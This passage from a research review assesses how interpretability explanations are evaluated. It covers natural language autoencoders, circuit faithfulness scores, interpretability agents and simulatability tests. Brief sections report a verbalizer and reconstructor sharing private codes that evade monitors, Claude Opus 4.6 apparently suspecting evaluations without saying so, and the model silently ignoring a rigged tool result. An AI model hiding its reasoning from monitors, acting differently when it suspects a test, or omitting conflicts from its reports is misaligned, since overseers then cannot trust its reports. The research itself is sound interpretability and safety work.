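A reconstructor that ignores the text and always returns the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the two averages were 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8. The formula compares vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the claims in the text are true.

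The reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then adds a penalty, based on the KL divergence, that grows as the verbalizer's choice of words moves away from its choice after the warm start.

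The readable style therefore comes from Claude, which was guessing from the text and never saw the activations. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", but the score can't establish that the method does this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes. They paraphrased the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Odd word choices and the order of the points therefore probably don't carry much of the information. These tests would not detect a code that uses false content. If the verbalizer always wrote "garden" when the input mentioned a kitchen, the reconstructor could learn the substitution, and a French translation would preserve it.

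### False claims that training does not remove

The texts make many claims that can be checked against the input, and a large share of these are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, report that its claims were true 64% of the time when they were about the theme of the text, 28% when about a person or other entity, and 24% when about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. They had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a text hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

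Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Another language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the input. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims rose, and so did the number of writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. An index averaging the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. In the finished NLAs, 78% to 84% of claims were unsupported, compared with 76% to 93% in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

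These percentages overstate the share of false claims, because they include claims that the input doesn't confirm as well as those it contradicts. They also come from an automated judge. But Zhang and Turner saw the same trend in their own run on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. (They call such claims "plausible", meaning true of the input text, not convincing.) The rate may have stayed flat in the Claude models because they are larger or because the claims were counted differently. None of the three groups found that ordinary NLA training made the descriptions more accurate.

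One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how a false text can still be informative. The input says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA generated the claim that his "actual full name is Kristopher Ellis", followed by two other names. Every name is wrong, but the text correctly indicates that the passage is about to state someone's real name. In the three reruns, a model that saw only the NLA's text could pick the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Blank and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that a text with false claims can help a monitor choose the right account of an activation from several, as long as the claims that distinguish those accounts are true.

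Zhang and Turner showed most directly that an NLA can score well even when almost all its claims are false. They told Claude to make every statement in its warm-start guesses false. After full training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were true.

Claude's false guesses still nearly always quoted the last word of the input correctly, even when the rest was invented. An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which describes the end of the input, reached 0.67. A few correct words about the last token may therefore account for most of the score. The experiment used one fairly small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the gap might be wider in other setups.

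Training removes some kinds of useless text. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up some of the limited tokens without helping the reconstructor. False details that vary with the input can survive, because they may carry some information about the topic.

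Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, which gives credit only for improving a single best guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly rules out up and down is informative, but it earns no reward because left and right average to zero, which was already the best guess. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from an activation pointing either up or right, the same text rules out up and so earns a reward. With this change, most claims were still unsupported, but their share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the texts stayed about as informative overall. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving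 Natural Language Autoencoders*, also developed extensions that reduce false claims. They found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, although results on all their evaluations improved at first.

### Checking one claim at a time

The FVE is an average over many activations, and even the score for a single text covers all its claims at once. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tried to find out which claims the reconstruction depends on. The test changes one claim in a text to a false alternative, runs the reconstructor again and measures the loss:

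grounding of a claim = score of the original text − score of the text with that claim changed

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the loss exceeds a threshold. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The texts as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded (4.2% with the loosest threshold and 1.6% with the strictest).

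The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses a lot. In a control, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But other checks also suggest that the score depends on the gist. It held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Probes trained on the activations recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. Many of the specifics may not be in the activation, in which case the verbalizer has to make them up.

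A description can be grounded and still be false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the right description of every activation is known. In all five standard runs, some false wording became essential to the reconstruction, as with the garden and the kitchen.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction depends on it | The score supports a correct description | The verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code |
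| Reconstruction does not depend on it | The claim is right, but the score is no evidence for it | The claim is wrong, and the score does not penalise it |

Testing with a second reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbalizer revealed the codes. The share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. A reconstruction score from the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer should therefore carry less weight than one from an independent reconstructor. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims did not help, because it learned to restructure its sentences in a way that raised the reward without making more claims grounded.

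Dingeto tests truth directly by comparing a claim with what an independent probe reads from the activation. This works reliably only if a probe can read the fact from the activation, so Dingeto also retrained the target model to keep chosen facts readable. In a model with 160 million parameters, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82% without the retraining. When an adversary edited the texts to make false claims that still got a high reconstruction score, the probe ranked the true claim higher 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

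The method has two large restrictions. Someone must choose in advance which facts to keep readable, yet NLAs are appealing because they may mention something nobody thought to look for. Retraining also changes the model, so the check cannot be applied as it stands to a model already in use. A claim that passes correctly states what the activation contains, but it may not describe the computation that follows, a question Dingeto explicitly leaves out.

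### Identifying an activation is not explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from its description, even perfectly, could not show whether the description is right about what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation by giving the reconstructor its rough location in activation space. The second half characterises the activation by assigning it a role in the computation.

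If we delete the second half and the reconstruction stays the same, the score was not evidence for that half. If we replace it with "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score changes only as much as the new words change the reconstructed vector. A false role described in similar words can therefore score as well as the true one. The Dallas experiment, by contrast, tested the role of the Texas features by changing them and observing the model's answer.

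One reply is that the score favours truth to some extent, since deleting true claims lowers it more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that the deleted claims were all about the input, such as which dynasty a passage concerns, and none described what the activation does. They also note that deleting a false claim related to the input lowers the score more than deleting an unrelated one. We would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right region, and true claims about the input are usually the closest.

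The argument seems right about what the score can establish, but it does not show that the characterising parts are usually false. Nobody has measured how often they are false, and some have held up when researchers tested them in other ways. In one case, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of on the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed features for "ends in 91" on the original question, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

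### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence that NLA texts describe causes comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering experiments. One used a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the line break already mentions a rabbit. This suggests that the model has planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

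Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

They then added Δ to the model's activation h at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength α:

new activation = h + α × (length of h) × Δ / (length of Δ)

When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An α of 0.5 is a large change, because the added vector is half as long as the activation.

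The edited text contains the word "mouse", so Δ might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. The researchers acknowledge this and offer a second experiment that avoids the problem. In it, the prompt contained a rule rewarding even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, without naming an answer, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

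These experiments show that the characterising words can affect the reconstruction. Changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstructed vector in a direction that affected the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that such words affect the score only by moving the vector. The steering tested the role, and it could have failed even with a high FVE. They also suggest a weaker reading of the result, in which Δ carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had stated that even numbers bring a penalty. The activation would still causally affect the choice, but it need not be a belief about the reward.

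Adding Δ shows what the added vector does, but the NLA's text is about what the original activation was doing. A strong enough push towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing at the line break. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text is a more direct test, because it removes whatever was there before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried this. It had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The evidence that the text describes a plan is therefore good for Haiku 3.5 and weaker for Opus 4.6, where the NLA may have been applied to the wrong layer or the plan may be spread over several tokens.

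Šekrst and Geld propose making the steering experiment a routine check. An auditor would edit each characterising clause and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the auditor marks the clause as unverified. If it does, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the behaviour changes as the clause implies. This would take little extra work, since the reconstructor already exists, but it would have the same gap unless it included a replacement test.

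Such a check is hardest to design for the claims that matter most to auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspects a test without saying so. They examined 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA text for any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response stated a suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model with a vector derived from a prompt about being tested.

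Something in the activations clearly differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it could represent the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief that a test is under way. The steering result doesn't rule this out, because a vector from a prompt about testing may represent the topic without the belief. In the rhyme example, a wrong description would have predicted the wrong last word, but here the competing descriptions predict the same changes in all three experiments. A higher FVE would not help to choose between them.

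## Does plausibility still play a part in judging mechanistic explanations?

A circuit's ablation score does not depend on whether people find the circuit convincing. But the score does not test the names given to the heads, which readers rely on to understand what the circuit does. Researchers choose a name partly by looking at which words a head attends to and thinking of a job that would explain the pattern, so a description may be accepted because it sounds right. Plausibility can also influence which circuits researchers study and publish, and how they grade new methods when they treat earlier descriptions as the correct answers.

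### Which circuits people get to read about

There is little direct evidence on how researchers choose the circuits they publish. Some of the selection happens before the experiments. Hanna and colleagues, for example, left out tasks that were too hard for GPT-2 small. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges. The program could handle only 3,000 candidate edges. Khadka left out induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence, because finding a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidates, half of all the edges in the model. This choice was practical, but it excluded one of the best-studied behaviours of transformers. If researchers often leave out large circuits for such reasons, the published ones make transformers look simpler than they are.

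Peer review could add to the problem. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers who read only the paper judge how appealing its story is, not whether it is true. They built an AI agent that reads the paper and reruns the code, and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. For example, one study of how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

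The 51 failures do not measure how much a plausible explanation misleads reviewers, because the experts could run the code too. The count also favors the agent, since a failure was included if any one of three runs reported it. When Bai and colleagues took away the agent's access to the code or its ability to run it, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average. But the restricted versions mostly erred by giving too many failing judgments, not by accepting plausible but wrong explanations. The study is therefore evidence that a paper's text is not enough to judge the work, but not that appealing circuits are judged more favorably.

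### Expert circuits as the answer key

Many researchers test a search method by checking whether it finds the components that experts described earlier. Khadka calls this "ground-truth recovery" and argues that it shows the circuit found by the search program is the real mechanism, because people identified those components independently of the program's reward. The circuit contained all seven published components for choosing gendered pronouns, a behaviour absent from the program's training, and 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

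These results are less impressive than they look, because the pronoun circuit had 628 edges. An attention head in GPT-2 small has roughly 420 of the model's 32,491 edges, so a random selection of 628 would include about eight edges for any given head:

628 × 420 / 32,491 ≈ 8

A random circuit of this size would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing a particular head altogether. It would almost always contain every published head, so the recovery score is close to worthless here. Khadka's other checks are better evidence. They found that the behaviour collapsed without the circuit and that random circuits of the same size were not faithful.

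A circuit can also closely match one that experts built by hand and still be unfaithful. According to *PAHQ* (2025), a paper on faster circuit search, Hanna and colleagues found circuits that shared 90% of their nodes with a hand-made circuit but had a faithfulness of only 51%, or even 0%. Overlap counts all components equally, but leaving out a single important one can break the circuit.

An expert's circuit is more like a measurement than the human gold labels that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. Someone who makes gold labels by marking the important words in a film review never looks at the model. Wang and colleagues intervened on the model they were describing and found heads that work against the right answer, which nobody would have guessed from the task. But they used one type of ablation on one set of prompts, so a better method may score lower because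 it disagrees with their circuit.

The experts' descriptions of what the heads do are much closer to gold labels. People chose their wording, so a method can score well by predicting what a sensible expert would say.

### An agent that explains six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested how useful such a score is. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the parts in the published circuit. For each part, the agent could look at attention patterns, see which words the part's output favours, and replace activations with those from other prompts. It proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to decide between them, and repeated this until it settled on a description, making about 14 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts by function.

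| Task | Model | Parts | Experts' groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object identification | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Completing a year with a later one | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Predicting acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming an object's colour | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

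A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the experts' descriptions, and a match with the right group counted as correct. The researchers also compared the agent's groups directly with the experts'. The agent agreed with the experts fairly well but rarely perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once, did about as well.

Some of this agreement is easy to get. In the task about years, the experts put all eight heads in one group and all four MLP layers in the other, so anyone could reproduce the grouping without running the model. In the task about boxes, they described 40 of the 64 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it. Describing every head that way would be correct about 62% of the time.

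The experts were not always right when they disagreed with the agent. An earlier study had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so the name does not describe what the head usually does on such text. Still, 42% is a strong tendency, and the head may behave more regularly on the prompts the experts used when they named it.

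The researchers also checked the value fetchers on 500 prompts. They measured how often each head attended most to the right object, how often its output favoured a wrong one, and how often replacing its activation made the right answer more likely, which would mean the head had been making that answer less likely. Several heads did not fit their description, so an agent that described them accurately would lose points.

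A high score might also come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. For the task about boxes, Claude said it did not know the published circuit but guessed a similar algorithm.

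Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude used the experimental results at all by mixing each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself. Accuracy on the indirect object circuit hardly changed until the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. Memory alone would not have caused that drop, so Claude was using the results. At lower noise levels, Claude may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern through the noise.

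### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not need the experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. Each head has query and key weights, which determine where it attends, and value and output weights, which determine what it passes on. The researchers swap one set at a time and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 if they do not move at all. The distance between two heads is the average of the two results:

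distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they pass on)

They then score a grouping of the heads by its silhouette. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the silhouette is 0.2. The score for a grouping is the average silhouette over all heads. This score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, about 0 if heads are as close to another group as to their own, and negative if they are closer to another group. The table gives the scores for the five tasks whose circuits contain only heads. The columns for the two systems show the mean over all runs, with the best run in brackets.

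| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

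The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, although the test uses no human opinions. This is good evidence that expert circuits are more than gold labels. But 0.21 is low on a scale that goes up to 1, and the experts' groups are barely separate on the colour task. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher on this test also tended to agree better with the experts. The exception was Pythia-160M, where the correlation was only 0.03.

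The test scores groups without their names, so it can't show whether the names are right. Swapping two heads that hardly affect the output will change little, even if they do different jobs, and backup heads could hide the effect of swapping two important ones. Two heads in different layers might also fail the test despite doing the same job, because their inputs are encoded differently. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

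### Circuits whose roles are known in advance

Another way to avoid relying on experts is to use models whose parts have known roles. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short programs. Since they knew which part carried out which step, they could write correct descriptions of 163 parts in 84 circuits. They left out indirect object identification because a model might remember it.

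Their agent proposes a role for each part and tests it by intervening on the model. With the best of four language models for each measure, it put 79% of the parts in the right one of five broad categories and described 83% of the overall tasks correctly. Removing the tests lowered accuracy on the categories only from 79% to 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 74% to 70% with GPT-5.4. Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified the task as often as the specialised agent on 31 circuits, about 77% of the time. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases and did not load the model at all in four.

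A correct answer key therefore removes the doubt about expert labels, but an agent can still match it by guessing. Guessing may work less well on real models. Khan and colleagues tested the agent on the ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, having established each part's role through their own interventions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had received the best ratings for its descriptions on the small models, the agent described one part correctly and seven wrongly, often mistaking a signal that only accompanies the answer for a cause of it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it got eight right and two partly right. The researchers conclude that nobody should accept a plausible explanation until it has passed a causal test.

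### Plausible words and recoverable circuits in the same models

If plausible explanations tended to come from models with faithful circuits, researchers could use plausibility as a rough guide to faithfulness. In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in classifiers that detect biased news sentences. They used 2,762 sentences, half of them biased. Experts had marked the words responsible for the bias, on average fewer than two per biased sentence.

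The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa, in two sizes each, twice: once in the ordinary way and once with an extra penalty that pushed the model's attention towards the marked words. To measure plausibility, they ranked the words of each sentence in three ways based on attention and scored how well each ranking picked out the marked words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiplying attention by its gradient worked best for all eight models.

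For the circuits, they replaced the marked words with a mask and looked for the attention heads whose original activations did most to change the output back. The output came from a probe that they trained on the model's final activations. They measured the gap between the average probability of "biased" that the probe gave to biased sentences and the average that it gave to unbiased ones:

retention = gap when only the circuit has its original activations / gap in the intact model

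| Model | Training | Plausibility | Gap in the intact model | Retention with 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.306 | 0.57 |
| BERT-base | Extra penalty | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.016 | 0.92 |
| BERT-large | Extra penalty | 0.54 | 0.063 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa-base | Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.126 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa-base | Extra penalty | 0.67 | 0.087 | 0.49 |
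| RoBERTa-large | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.047 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | Extra penalty | 0.66 | 0.071 | 0.03 |

The rank correlation between the two scores over the eight models was about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models. The penalty was supposed to raise plausibility, but it did so only for RoBERTa-large, where retention fell. For RoBERTa-base, plausibility fell slightly while retention rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

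The highest retention, 0.92, means very little because it is a share of a gap of only 0.016, and removing the same 30 heads left the gap almost unchanged. The BERT-large classifier did well, with an F1 of 0.81, so the probe probably missed most of what the classifier uses. Both scores also depend on the experts' marks. The circuit test measures how well the heads carry information from the marked words, so a head that responds to other signs of bias does not count towards the score.

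The study supports measuring the two criteria separately, but it does not show whether plausible circuits are more faithful. It compares the plausibility of highlighted words with the recoverability of a set of heads, and nobody rated how plausible the heads were.

### Why an explanation still has to be readable

People should still have a say, because an explanation that nobody can understand does not explain anything, however faithful it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input, a case much like the printout of a model's weights. The record is accurate, but it compresses nothing, and a reader would learn very little from it.

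Published circuits can come close to this. Khadka's program still returned circuits of 290 to 700 edges after a short round of extra training on each new behaviour. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small (about 325 to 650), and noted that larger circuits should be more faithful but less interpretable. A person can check edges one at a time but can't keep hundreds in mind, so someone has to group and name them, which brings back the problem with names.

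Readability is separate from plausibility. We can test whether an explanation is readable by asking people to restate it or say what it implies. They do not need to judge whether it is true, so the test does not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against asking people to judge faithfulness. Readability is a reasonable requirement for an explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation is correct, since the fluent but false texts that language models write about activations are also readable. If researchers applied the requirement too strictly, they would have nothing to report about behaviours such as induction in GPT-2 small, whose circuit does seem to be large.

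### Explanatory virtues as a replacement

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to replace personal preference with what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They start from a case where two groups of researchers analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms that both seemed valid. They collect more than a dozen virtues from four philosophical traditions. Falsifiability is compulsory, and the most important of the others are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on new observations) and being hard to vary.

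They illustrate the last of these with an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which it does not. But we could replace Demeter with another god and keep every prediction. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and its predictions depend on every detail. If no prediction depends on the name given to an attention head, we can change that name as easily as the goddess's.

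Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data. The explanation's score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus the explanation's length in bits, and the explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. For example, a 40-bit explanation that gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰ scores −20 − 40 = −60. If an exception adds 3 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁵, the score rises to −15 − 43 = −58, so the original was not hard to vary. Exchanging one god for another in the myth leaves its score unchanged, so the myth counts as easy to vary only under a stricter rule that requires every small edit to lower the score.

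Researchers can measure some of the virtues now, but not all of them:

| Virtue | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | State in advance which result of an intervention would refute the explanation | Nothing in principle |
| Accuracy | Ablation scores and interchange interventions | Agreement on the ablation and the prompts |
| Fruitfulness | Tests on new prompts and new interventions | A rule for how different the new cases should be |
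| Simplicity | Counting parts, or the bits needed to describe features | An agreed measure; the shortest possible program is uncomputable |
| Being hard to vary | Removing a part or changing one claim | A full search of small edits, and an agreed measure of complexity |

Compact proofs test accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers use the explanation to prove that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed value or a proof that takes less computation to check. Neither measure depends on how convincing the explanation sounds. However, when Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

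They offer a rubric with three grades for the remaining virtues, such as unifying several observations or appealing to general laws, and they used it themselves to grade four kinds of method. Circuits scored well on accuracy and falsifiability, moderately on simplicity, and badly on fruitfulness and unification, partly because researchers usually study each circuit on its own. These grades are expert judgements too. They are easier to dispute because the rubric defines each grade, but two careful readers could still disagree.

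Preferring simpler explanations can also lead to a false one. In the "A or B" model, for example, choosing the smallest circuit rules out the only complete one. Testing for fruitfulness would reveal the mistake only if the new observations included interventions on the model's parts.

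## Can a person or another model predict the transformer from the explanation?

When an explanation highlights words, simulatability means predicting the model's output on a new input. A mechanistic explanation can also be used to predict what happens when somebody changes the model's activations, and it can be good for one kind of prediction and useless for the other. In the "A or B" model, the circuit {A} predicts the output for every ordinary input but fails when a researcher forces B to 1. The Dallas attribution graph correctly predicted the effect of replacing the Texas features with California ones, but it describes a single prompt, so a reader would have to guess what the model does with another.

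Most people who use a model can't change its activations, so predictions about new inputs matter more to them than predictions about interventions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, note that interpretability researchers often test the effects of interventions but rarely try to predict outputs on unseen inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a full understanding of a model might allow such predictions even for unfamiliar kinds of data, but describes detecting failures on such data as a significant challenge for current methods.

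Simulatability is how well a person or another model can predict the transformer's outputs from understanding the explanation. This depends largely on the names and descriptions of the parts. A circuit produces outputs by itself, so its ablation score measures how well it predicts the transformer without anyone having to understand it. But anyone who can run the circuit can run the whole transformer instead and get the exact answer.

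### The missing studies with people

Two searches of arXiv found no study in which people received circuits, features or attribution graphs and had to predict a language model's behavior. The searches did not cover the rest of the web, so such a study may exist. The closest result, *FaCT* (2025), concerns an image classifier. Its 38 participants looked at the images that most strongly activated each of the classifier's concepts and judged how interpretable the concepts were, but did not have to predict anything.

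In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer, but their predictor is a language model. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains a given city, and described groups of neurons that play similar roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 read each description and predicted how much the group would raise or lower the logits of the most likely answers. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the estimated effects. Over eight groups, labels written by people averaged 0.65 and descriptions written by a language model averaged 0.81. For the group that people had labelled "Dallas", their label scored 0.61 and the model's description scored 0.95.

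This test concerns how the neurons affect the output, whereas most scores for neuron labels concern only when a neuron is active. But the comparison favours the language model, because the system writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on the same prompts. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation. Even a perfect score would only mean that the description conveys what one group of neurons contributes, which is not enough to predict the model's answer.

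### Repeating the other name

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried an early version of a simulatability test on their own circuit. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, so they expected GPT-2 small to do worse if the other name also occurred twice. They took prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to somebody, and inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which leaves "Mary" as the right answer. As a control, they used "John" in the inserted sentence instead.

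| Prompts | Average logit difference | Prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra "John" (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Knowing the circuit had led the researchers to a correct prediction about new inputs. But they acknowledged that the prompts are simple enough to find without the circuit, given enough effort. A person who knew only the task might also guess that it gets harder when both names occur twice. To find out how much the circuit helps, we would need predictions from people who know the circuit and from people who don't, much as Hase and Bansal compared students' predictions with and without explanations.

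The description of the circuit also gets the size of the effect wrong. If the model discards repeated names, it has none left when both are repeated, so a reader might expect it to guess and be wrong about half the time. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of these prompts. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis did not cover.

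Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts, 200 of each kind. They also tried prompts with "Mary" three times and "John" twice, where the model should answer "John" if it discards the most frequent name.

| "Mary" / "John" in the prompt | Prediction from the description | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference |
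|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | "Mary" | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| 2 / 2 | No preference | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| 3 / 2 | "John" | 3.17 | 1.23 |

Neither the description nor the circuit predicts the model well on the new prompts. Someone relying on the description would expect the model to fail, while someone running the circuit would expect it to do nearly as well as before. The model's preference lies in between. Circuit faithfulness, here the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, was 0.90 on the original prompts but 1.29 and 2.59 on the new ones.

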